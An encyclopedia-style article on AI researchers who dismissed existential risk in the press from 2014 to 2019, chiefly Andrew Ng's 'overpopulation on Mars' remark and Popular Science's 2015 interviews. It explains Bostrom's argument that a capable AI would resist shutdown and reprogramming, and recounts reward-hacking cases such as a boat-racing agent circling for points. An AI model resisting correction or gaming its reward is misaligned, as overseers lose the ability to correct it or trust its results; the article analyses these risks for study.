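# AI researchers who dismissed existential risk in the press, 2014–2019

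## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the researchers' objections

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Before 2014, the subject appeared mostly in conference papers and specialist books. Within nine months, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates all spoke about it publicly, and reporters asked people who built AI systems whether the warnings were justified. Several of the best-known researchers, among them Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, said the worry was misplaced.

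Here, a warner is someone the press quoted as saying that advanced AI may threaten humanity and deserves attention now, and a dismisser is someone quoted as saying that this threat does not deserve present concern. Both words describe the quotation and imply no judgment of it.

### The warnings

The first warning came from Stephen Hawking and three other scientists in The Independent on 1 May 2014. Prompted by the new film *Transcendence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had co-written the field's standard textbook; the other two, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists. The four reasoned that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine cleverer than people could repeatedly improve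 its own design. They gave no date, but they compared AI to a message from aliens who will land in "a few decades". They also complained that hardly anyone outside a handful of non-profit institutes was doing serious research on how to prepare.

In July Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. The Financial Times later reported that it had reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Gates and Musk recommended it.

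Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, said at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium on 24 October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", a phrase that stuck. He likened AI's makers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will keep the demon in check. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, described this as a warning "in no uncertain terms". The fuller quotation in The Week's *Bill Gates* is more guarded. There Musk says that, if he had to guess, our biggest existential threat is "probably" AI, and he asks for some regulatory oversight so that nobody does something very foolish.

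Hawking's best-known sentence was broadcast on 2 December, according to Rappler. His interviewer had only asked about the new software that helped him speak. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he answers that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He added that it would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that people couldn't compete because they evolve slowly. By saying "would", he made a bolder forecast than Bostrom, who had written that he could not exclude a slow takeoff.

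A much milder document, an open letter, appeared in January 2015. It followed a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark had co-founded, held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January and reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign. Thousands more signed later. The press covered the letter immediately, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists thirteen outlets, including the BBC and Industry Week.

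The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was milder than the warnings of Hawking and Musk, and does not mention extinction or superintelligence. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed. So did LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of the neural networks behind the recent progress, and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI and would soon argue in print that the danger was remote.

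A longer research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), who wrote the first draft, began with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then turned to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that researchers' estimates of the odds of such machines varied widely, but that few would say with great confidence that the odds were negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933. They argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house.

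The insurance argument is a sound reason for some research, but it doesn't support Musk's guess that AI is the biggest threat humanity faces. The drafters also quoted a panel that the field's main professional association had convened in 2008–09. Its members recorded "overall skepticism" about an explosive growth of machine intelligence but still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Signing the letter is therefore good evidence that someone favoured research on safety, but not that they shared Hawking's fear.

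Gates spoke last, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in late January, when a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*, he answered that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that "a few decades after that" they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

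### Bostrom's argument

Hawking, Musk and Gates had given only brief warnings, but Bostrom had set out the reasoning in a book. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is narrower than wisdom.

He began with the point that a capable system pursues whatever objective it has. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Greater intelligence would make it better at counting but would give it no reason to prefer something that people care about. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted in a footnote that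 it does not predict which minds engineers are likely to build.

Bostrom (2015) argued that the objective people write down will be incomplete. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a talk for a general audience, he imagined an AI with the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the world and puts electrodes into people's facial muscles, because that is a surer way to make them smile. He admitted that this was a cartoon, and compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark borrowed a more everyday example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to collect as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and collect it again forever. This failure doesn't require superintelligence,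 so researchers with no interest in the far future could take it seriously.

An engineer who sees the vacuum cleaner misbehave would ordinarily switch it off and rewrite the instruction. The last step in Bostrom's argument is that a very capable system may be hard to correct this way. Whatever its goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and the goal stays the same, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and reprogramming even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. A superintelligent system could also anticipate attempts to stop it and plan around them. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated this as an open problem that researchers could work on, and thought it might be possible to design systems that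 do not try to avoid shutdown.

Bostrom concluded from these steps that the default outcome of building a superintelligence was likely to be catastrophic, and that people should solve the control problem before they needed the solution. Much also depended on how fast a system's intelligence grows, which he expressed as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system starts to improve itself, that effort grows with its intelligence, and the growth may keep accelerating unless the difficulty rises as fast.

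*Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's largely favourable review, reported objections from two of Bostrom's most careful critics. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher of AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress. Both objections are reasons to doubt that a single machine would suddenly take over, but neither solves the problem of an incomplete objective. A slow takeoff would, however, give people far more time to notice a fault and repair it.

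Bostrom did not claim that such machines were near. Brundage quotes the book's summary, which gave human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. In the talk, Bostrom cited a survey that asked experts when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI able to do almost any job at least as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050. His answer in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* to how long we have before a machine becomes superintelligent begins "Nobody knows." Brundage complained that many opinion pieces tried to debunk Gates and Musk by pointing to the limits of present AI. He said these pieces missed the argument that safety might take so long to work out that the research should begin decades ahead.

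### What AI could do in 2015

AI systems were still limited in 2014 and 2015. The open letter listed the field's successes as speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering, and called these "component tasks". Hawking and his co-authors pointed to a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! and to assistants such as Siri. Bostrom was struck that a single program could learn one Atari game after another from raw images.

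Much of this worked poorly outside narrow conditions. Translation programs conveyed the gist of a page but garbled long sentences. Siri could set an alarm but could not keep track of a conversation. Cleverbot, a chat program, fooled some people into thinking it was human, but it did so by reusing what it had learned from past conversations. At the start of 2015, no program had beaten a professional at the board game Go without a handicap. Bostrom himself told his audience that AI was "still nowhere near" a human being's ability to learn and plan across different fields.

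Those who warned of existential risk from AI and those who dismissed the warnings agreed about what existing systems could do. Neural networks had overtaken older methods of image recognition only in 2012, and researchers who spent their days training them to tell dog breeds apart had decent grounds for thinking human-level AI was a long way off. But they could not tell from this work how long the fast progress would last, or what a much more capable system would do.

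### Five claims in the objections

In their replies to the press, the researchers made five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They usually combined several of them, often in one sentence.

The timing claim is that human-level AI or superintelligence is too far off to matter now. One AI researcher wrote "Centuries most likely" in a comment on superintelligence that the website BioEdge reprinted. The path claim is that the methods of the time do not lead to human-level AI, however much anyone improves them. Some experts in the Financial Times came close to this claim when they suggested that the field was still several breakthroughs away from a machine that "thinks".

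According to the goals claim, an intelligent machine would have no drive to harm people or resist control unless someone built it in. The everyday version is that a chess program does not want to take over the world, and a better one won't either. Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research arm, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Days before Gates's answer, he told an interviewer that he "fundamentally" did not think people would lose control of AI. According to The Week, his reason was that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. His prediction therefore depends on people actually taking that care.

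The priority claim is that work on the risk is unproductive for now, or distracts from nearer harms such as job loss. An unnamed Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a top ten of existential threats. The last claim, the consensus claim, is that only outsiders worry about the risk, not the people who build AI. Popular Science made this claim in a headline, "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better", two days after Gates had written on Reddit.

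A person can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. The methods of 2015 might have been a dead end while a better method was only two years away, or they might have been sufficient but needed another century of improvements in computers. The claim about goals concerns what a machine would do once it exists, which doesn't depend on when it is built.

People most often jumped from the claim that dangerous machines were far off to the claim that safety work was not yet a priority. Suppose that dangerous machines are T years away and that the safety work takes W years. Researchers can then wait T minus W years before they begin. Even a good argument that T is large doesn't show how large W is, and if W is large too, researchers may need to start now. But Bostrom granted that some of the work might have to wait until people knew the machine's design, so even he gave the second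 claim some support.

Unlike the other claims, the consensus claim is about what researchers believed, so whether it is true does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Its strong form, that only outsiders worried, was false in 2015. Russell worked in the field, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed other worried researchers. One was David McAllester, a machine learning researcher who thought machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves one day and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". Such a list cannot show how common these worries were among researchers, which would take a survey.

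Horvitz did not believe that people would lose control of AI, but he signed the open letter and wrote the founding paper of a hundred-year study at Stanford that includes loss of control to a superintelligence as a research topic. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, as a less gloomy voice than Hawking. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and was betting that it would be a force for good, but he also said that nobody could know whether such a machine would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us.

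The warnings' forecasts should also be considered separately from the concerns they raised. Gates predicted a timescale of decades and judged that the matter deserved concern. His timescale could prove too short or too long without settling whether the concern was justified. Hawking predicted that an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. That could turn out wrong, and a machine that improved only slowly might still have the wrong objective.

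## Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, Andrew Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison, which people still quoted years later, combined a claim about timing with a claim about priorities.

Ng was then Baidu's chief scientist. The company had hired him in May 2014 to head its research organisation, according to MIT Technology Review, and planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new laboratory and development office in Silicon Valley. He had earlier taught machine learning at Stanford, co-founded the online education company Coursera, and led the Google Brain project, which trained large neural networks.

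Ng made the remark to Fusion, a news site whose articles later moved to Splinter. Splinter's copy, *The case against killer robots*, has no byline, but the author was probably Alexis Madrigal, who covered technology for Fusion at the time. The author spoke to Ng the day before the article came out. Siegel (2015), in *The case against killer robots*, linked to the article from the robotics site Robohub on 27 February, so the conversation took place on 26 February at the latest.

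### The Fusion interview

Ng said existing software was "amazing and creating tons of value", but he saw no realistic path from it to software that would "turn evil". When the reporter asked whether it might cause mischief short of extinction, Ng distinguished intelligence from sentience, the capacity to feel and be aware. He said self-driving cars, speech recognition and search engines were becoming more intelligent, but most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to sentience or consciousness.

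The reporter then asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years if AI and computer hardware kept improving. Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", citing machine translation as an example. Translation systems had "read" nearly all the world's parallel English and Chinese text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

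"Notice that he didn't actually answer the question", the reporter told readers. The remark was fair, because Ng had explained that he thought a path was missing but had not said how long it would take to find one.

Ng said that people may have colonised Mars in a few hundred years, and that overpopulation there might be a serious problem. Someone might ask how he could not care about all the people dying of pollution on Mars, and his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He applied the same reasoning to AI. Some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he didn't know which, but it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

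Ng seems to have used "hundreds of years" to mean "very far off" more than as a forecast. He gave that figure for the settlement of Mars and for evil AI, and again later in the interview for when computers might be creative.

The distinction between intelligence and sentience does not answer Bostrom either. The machine in Bostrom's cartoon that puts electrodes into people's faces needs to plan well and have a badly chosen goal, but it does not need to feel anything. It also doesn't "turn" evil, because it pursues the same goal throughout. Ng was answering the worry as films present it, though the reporter had invited this by asking about sentience. The translation example is better evidence, but it shows only that people learn from far less text than machines do, not that a machine has to learn as people do before it can translate as well as they can.

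The article presented Ng as a practitioner correcting amateurs. It described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", and its headline described Ng as "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", a framing the blogger Scott Alexander later complained about. But the reporter also mentioned Demis Hassabis, who was working on AI too. He had founded the AI company DeepMind and had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google.

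Ng had made most of his case before he used the Mars comparison. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, an interview that the online magazine Backchannel published on 2 February, Garling (2015) asked him whether AI was a potential threat. Ng wrote back that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown and that intelligence did not imply sentience. He pointed to the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose jobs self-driving cars might affect, and called the talk of killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from that conversation. He later used the Mars comparison to illustrate the same view about priorities, and added that he did not know what useful work on the problem would look like.

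### How the remark changed

In March 2015 Ng spoke at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. insideHPC's *Livestream GTC Keynote on Deep Learning at Baidu at 11:00am PT* (2015) said he would separate hype from reality, and mentioned killer robots as part of the hype. The Register, a technology news site, summarized his view in a one-sentence headline saying that fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Max Tegmark later quoted that sentence in his book *Life 3.0*, calling it an eloquent statement of "the techno-skeptic position" in the passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise.

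The fullest later version appeared in Wired in May 2015. In Garling's *Andrew Ng* (2015), Ng says that hundreds of years from now, if people invent a technology nobody has yet heard of, "maybe a computer could turn evil". He compares this to overpopulation on Mars and asks, since nobody has set foot there, "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" He also says that the future is very uncertain and he does not know what will happen in five years. That uncertainty is a good reason not to design safeguards for a particular machine, but it leaves him no good reason to be sure that the machine is centuries away.

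By March 2016, Ng's remark no longer included the point about productivity. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported from a San Francisco conference that Ng had said "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Ng's other comments were much milder. He accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he did not object to other people forming committees to study the question, though he did not want to join one. The night before, a Google program had won a game of Go using methods that, according to Higginbotham, went beyond the supervised learning behind most commercial AI.

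The short form of Ng's remark, which used the phrase "killer robots", also changed its subject. Ng had originally talked about AI turning evil, and he wrote of "evil superintelligence" in a Quora answer that HuffPost republished while he was still at Baidu. But campaigners also used "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Building those weapons required no breakthrough in machine intelligence. Hot Air's *We can now build autonomous killing machines. That's a bad idea* (2015), published in the same month as the Fusion interview, treated them as already feasible.

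*AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) conflated autonomous weapons with the distant risk that Ng had dismissed. It described an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, then cited Ng as an observer who was less concerned. Its version of his remark ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", but in 2015 Ng had said that he did not know how to work on the problem. A reader of the 2017 commentary would think he had promised that there was enough time to solve the problem of weapons that engineers could already make.

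Ng became firmer about jobs. In January, he said in The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017) that the real issue was jobs, not "the specter of evil AI killer robots or Terminator". Two months later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he thought people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash job displacement. He left Baidu that month, when its AI group had more than 1,300 people, according to Robohub's *Baidu loses A.I. star Andrew Ng* (2017). In a later interview, Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he again said that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that nobody could "even see a clear shot" at it.

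### Asteroids and air

The best-known answer to Ng came from Stuart Russell in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum. Russell took "overpopulation on the planet Mars" as the standard statement of the view that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. He replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. People would begin an emergency project at once, because they would not know in advance how much time they needed.

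Russell also objected to the comparison itself. He argued that overpopulation on Mars sounds silly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived.

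The comparison to a Mars plan that makes no provision for air is the stronger of his answers, and Ng had unintentionally supported it. In the same Wired interview, Ng compared AI to building a rocket ship, with neural networks as the engine and data as the fuel. The asteroid comparison is weaker because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and date of impact, and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect, whereas in 2015 nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive or how it would work.

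Still, Russell's point about lead time holds even if the date of human-level AI is unknown. If preparation takes L years, work must start L years before the earliest date on which one is unwilling to be unprepared, and that date may be much earlier than the best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2015 thinks human-level AI needs one breakthrough, that the breakthrough has the same small chance of coming each year, and that the chance it has arrived reaches 50 percent only in 2215. The chance that it has arrived within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/200).

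| Chance of being caught that one will accept | Date when the odds reach it | Start if L = 10 years | Start if L = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2215 | 2205 | 2185 |
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2015 |
| 5% | 2030 | 2020 | 2000 |

Two people can share a forecast fairly summarized as "hundreds of years" and still need to start preparing at different times. One who accepts even odds of being caught unprepared can leave the work to distant descendants, but one who accepts only a 10 percent chance and thinks preparation takes 30 years has to start in 2015.

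Ng could answer that one breakthrough is too few. If the machine needs three in sequence, each with the same constant yearly chance, and the odds still reach 50 percent in 2215, the chance of arrival by 2045 drops from about 10 percent to below 1 percent, because three discoveries in a row are unlikely to all come early. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many discoveries were missing in 2015, which the translation example did not specify. In his Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A*, Ng wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough but none of them could predict when it would come. That is closer to the single unpredictable event in the table than to a confident forecast that the machine is centuries away.

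### Could early work have been productive?

Ng's better defence, which does not depend on dates, is that a year of work in 2015 may count for less than a year of work later, and for nothing if the machine turns out to be of a kind nobody had imagined. An engineer in 1850 who set out to make air travel safe would have studied balloons. Ng made this point in passing when he spoke of a technology "that we haven't heard of yet". On the forum LessWrong, where many readers took the risk from AI seriously, one wrote in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") that his remark about not knowing how to work on the problem productively seemed accurate "even after looking into the issue". Another answered that Ng had chosen a problem that would be absurd to work on, and so had made the worry itself look absurd.

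If useful work cannot begin until the design is known, starting early does not help. The work will then be finished in time only if the gap between knowing the design and running the machine is longer than L, the time the work takes. If the gap is shorter, the remedy would be to delay the machine. Ng's defence is therefore a good reason not to fund research in 2015, but it gives little reason to be relaxed about the risk.

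In the Quora answer, Ng also blamed fears of evil AI for leading policy makers and leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He named no examples, and the sums known at the time were small. Hot Air reported that Musk had given $10 million in January 2015 for research on the ethics of AI, one thirtieth of what Baidu planned to spend on a single site.

Research funded by Musk's gift offers a test of the "not productive" claim. The gift went to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in July 2015. One grant went to Russell, whose group at Berkeley studied machines that are uncertain what people want and try to learn it from their behavior. The group proved that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's decision is evidence about its real objective. This offers an answer to the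 step in Bostrom's argument about machines that resist correction, though the work has remained mostly theoretical.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set out to find problems that researchers could study on existing systems, which Ng had said he could not do. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its objective did not include avoiding damage. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use behavior it learned in an office in a factory where that behavior is dangerous. Its owner could not check every room, so it had to learn from occasional feedback.

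Six months later OpenAI reported a real case of the cover-up problem. Its program earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. In 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had also co-written the 2016 paper, worked with researchers at DeepMind on a way to avoid having to write down a reward. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot trained on those predictions. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, and did it more gracefully than when trained with a reward function the researchers had spent about two hours writing.

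OpenAI later used the same method on language models. In 2022 it reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, received the same kind of training. Large language models barely existed in 2015, so this is fairly direct evidence that safety research can apply to a technology the researchers did not foresee.

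This does not prove that the research reduced existential risk. Training on human preferences made chatbots far more useful, which probably sped up the race to build stronger ones. The method also depends on people being able to tell which of two answers is better, and they may not be able to when a system knows much more than they do. Researchers had listed this as an open problem in 2016. Companies that wanted usable products might well have found the method without any concern about safety.

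Ng's own career supports both sides of the argument. In 2000 he and Russell published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Russell's safety research builds on it. Ng had therefore helped produce a useful tool for the problem 15 years before he said he did not know how to work on it, but he had done so as ordinary research, with no thought of runaway machines.

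On balance, the priority claim as Ng made it in 2015 was wrong. Within two years, other researchers had found problems they could work on, and some of the results were useful. No one yet knows whether the work will help with a superintelligence.

### Ng since 2023

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng did not sign it. He wrote that the existential risks he thought about were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them. But he did spend time on the question, which he had declined to do in 2016. He asked publicly to hear from people who saw a route from AI to extinction, and in June he recorded a conversation with Hinton. The two agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a common view of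 the risks, as climate scientists had.

He came away unconvinced. That October he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. That motive does not easily explain why many academics had signed the statement. In December he described a small experiment in his newsletter, The Batch. He gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause them. He varied the wording, but the model never called the function. It proposed things like a publicity campaign instead.

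The experiment at least addresses Bostrom's argument rather than the film version, since it offers a machine a catastrophic shortcut to a harmless goal. It shows that GPT-4 had absorbed enough of what people care about to refuse an obvious shortcut. It provides little evidence about less obvious shortcuts, or about a system capable enough to find them itself. GPT-4 had also been trained on human preferences, so its good behaviour came partly from research that Ng had once thought unproductive.

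In 2024 Ng campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, since the same electric motor can go into a blender or a bomb. By then he was saying that artificial general intelligence was decades away, perhaps longer. This was still a claim about timing, but the difference between decades and hundreds or thousands of years matters because preparation may itself take decades.

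The rest of his outlook has changed less. OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng*, a notice of an interview from about 2023, takes its headline from his question about whether the world is better off with more intelligence or less. The question rests on the assumption that greater intelligence will serve good ends, which the orthogonality thesis denies. In *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, a profile from the end of 2025, he still calls AI "limited", the word he used in the Quora answer about a decade earlier. He seems calmer about work than in 2016, when he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". The profile doesn't cover his views on systems released since then.

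## Popular Science and its deep learning researchers in 2015

Between January and March 2015, the journalist Erik Sofge wrote three articles for Popular Science, an American magazine for general readers. He interviewed several working researchers, while Fusion had cited only one against Musk and Hawking. He argued that people who built AI did not share the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates. In May, the blogger Scott Alexander answered Sofge and others who had made this argument by listing researchers who did share those fears.

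### A letter to the "tricked"

Sofge wrote the first article, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the same week the Future of Life Institute released its own open letter. He accused CNET and BBC News of turning a calm document into a doomsday story without interviewing anyone who had worked on it. His complaint about the coverage was largely fair. The academics Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) agreed in a computing journal that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter.

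Sofge interviewed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, who was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told him that superintelligence was one angle people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

Selman argued on technical grounds that a task can be possible in principle and still be out of reach, because adding resources to a system does not make it explosively more capable. The standard example is a program that finds the right setting for n yes-or-no variables by trying every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. If improving an AI is like this, each improvement a machine makes to itself will soon be harder than the last.

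This is a serious objection to Hawking's idea of a machine that improves itself ever faster. It has less force against programs that learn, because they don't try every combination. No computer could examine every possible game of Go, yet fourteen months later a program beat one of the world's best players after learning which moves were worth examining. The objection also doesn't address the problem of giving a machine an incomplete goal, and on that problem Selman's view was close to Bostrom's. He thought it reasonable to study how to make sure that systems "don't achieve their goals by something dramatically different than you could anticipate".

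He also told Sofge that the mainstream of the field expected computers to reach human-level performance within 10 or 20 years, but only at some abilities, such as speech and vision. He said it was "much less clear" whether they would become great programmers or mathematicians.

Selman thought that "a few people" should try to define the problem of runaway AI, as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Sofge concluded more harshly that until someone shows such a catastrophe to be possible in principle, "there's nothing to safeguard against". That is a stricter test than the one in the letter's research agenda, which treated a non-negligible probability as sufficient.

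Sofge acknowledged that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but placed them "in the extreme minority" and gave no figures. When Musk announced his $10 million gift, Sofge added an update conceding that he had underplayed the institute's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

### What the four researchers told Sofge

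Two weeks later Gates wrote on Reddit that he was concerned too, and Sofge replied in Popular Science with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge had already questioned four people for a print article, and he now published their answers at length, "with little to no editing or cherry-picking". He said he had picked them for their experience with machine learning and deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, and not for their published opinions. They were Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, founders of the start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio, head of a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal.

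Vicarious was a natural choice because Musk had invested in it, which he said he did to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. Sofge asked what time and resources the company spent on guarding against superintelligence. He concluded from Phoenix's reply that it spent none and that the subject was "simply not on their radar". The reasoning appears in a line from the answers that the magazine set in large type: "Artificial superintelligence isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident."

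Both founders had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter by 11 January, according to CSER. Their signing is compatible with Sofge's summary because the letter did not mention superintelligence.

George explained his view more fully a year later in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all* (2016). He imagined a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and dries up the oceans as well. He thought it very unlikely that a robot could be clever enough to work out how to do this but not clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. He wrote that researchers had to give computers common sense before they reached even the first level of AI.

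George is probably right that a machine too stupid to understand a request about a spill could not drain an ocean. But his argument covers only misunderstanding. A machine could know that people want the oceans left alone and still act on a different objective, just as a tobacco company can know that smoking causes lung cancer and still sell cigarettes. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about machines that understand what people want but have other goals.

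George also expected progress to come in visible steps. He thought each milestone would be interesting and commercially valuable, so companies would probably share it. If progress did come in visible steps, people would have time to correct mistakes. But commercial value is a poor reason to expect openness, since it also leads companies to keep secrets.

LeCun's answers were more mixed than Sofge's headline. He told Sofge that intelligence and autonomy were different things, an argument he developed over the following years. He also addressed the question of what would stop a benevolent superintelligent machine from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted part of his answer, in which he observed that most people who asked this "are not themselves A.I. researchers,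 or even computer scientists". That part describes the questioners but doesn't answer their question. A better reply, that a truly benevolent machine would want to stay benevolent, follows from Bostrom's point about machines protecting their goals.

LeCun said Musk's remark that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Alexander later quoted a longer statement by LeCun on Slate Star Codex. It almost certainly comes from the same answer, because it mentions both Musk and Bengio, and Sofge introduced Bengio as the person LeCun had just referred to. In it, LeCun says that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He compares this to the bioethics panels of the 1970s, which met before genetic engineering was in wide use, and adds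 that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time".

Bengio had the most to say. Sofge asked him whether AI research was inherently dangerous and whether superintelligence was inevitable, and reported that Bengio spoke about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". One of the researchers said they would be "baffled" if they could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future.

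The March issue dropped most of these qualifications. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Sofge wrote that few people who worked in AI were "particularly worried about runaway superintelligence". George said the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. The article only paraphrased LeCun, who stressed that human-level AI was a difficult "if not hopeless" goal, and it left out his call for precautions. Bengio said his colleagues were worried about fear-mongering, which might turn away investors and students and lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. Sofge concluded that the field's most urgent task was "the branding challenge, not the technological one".

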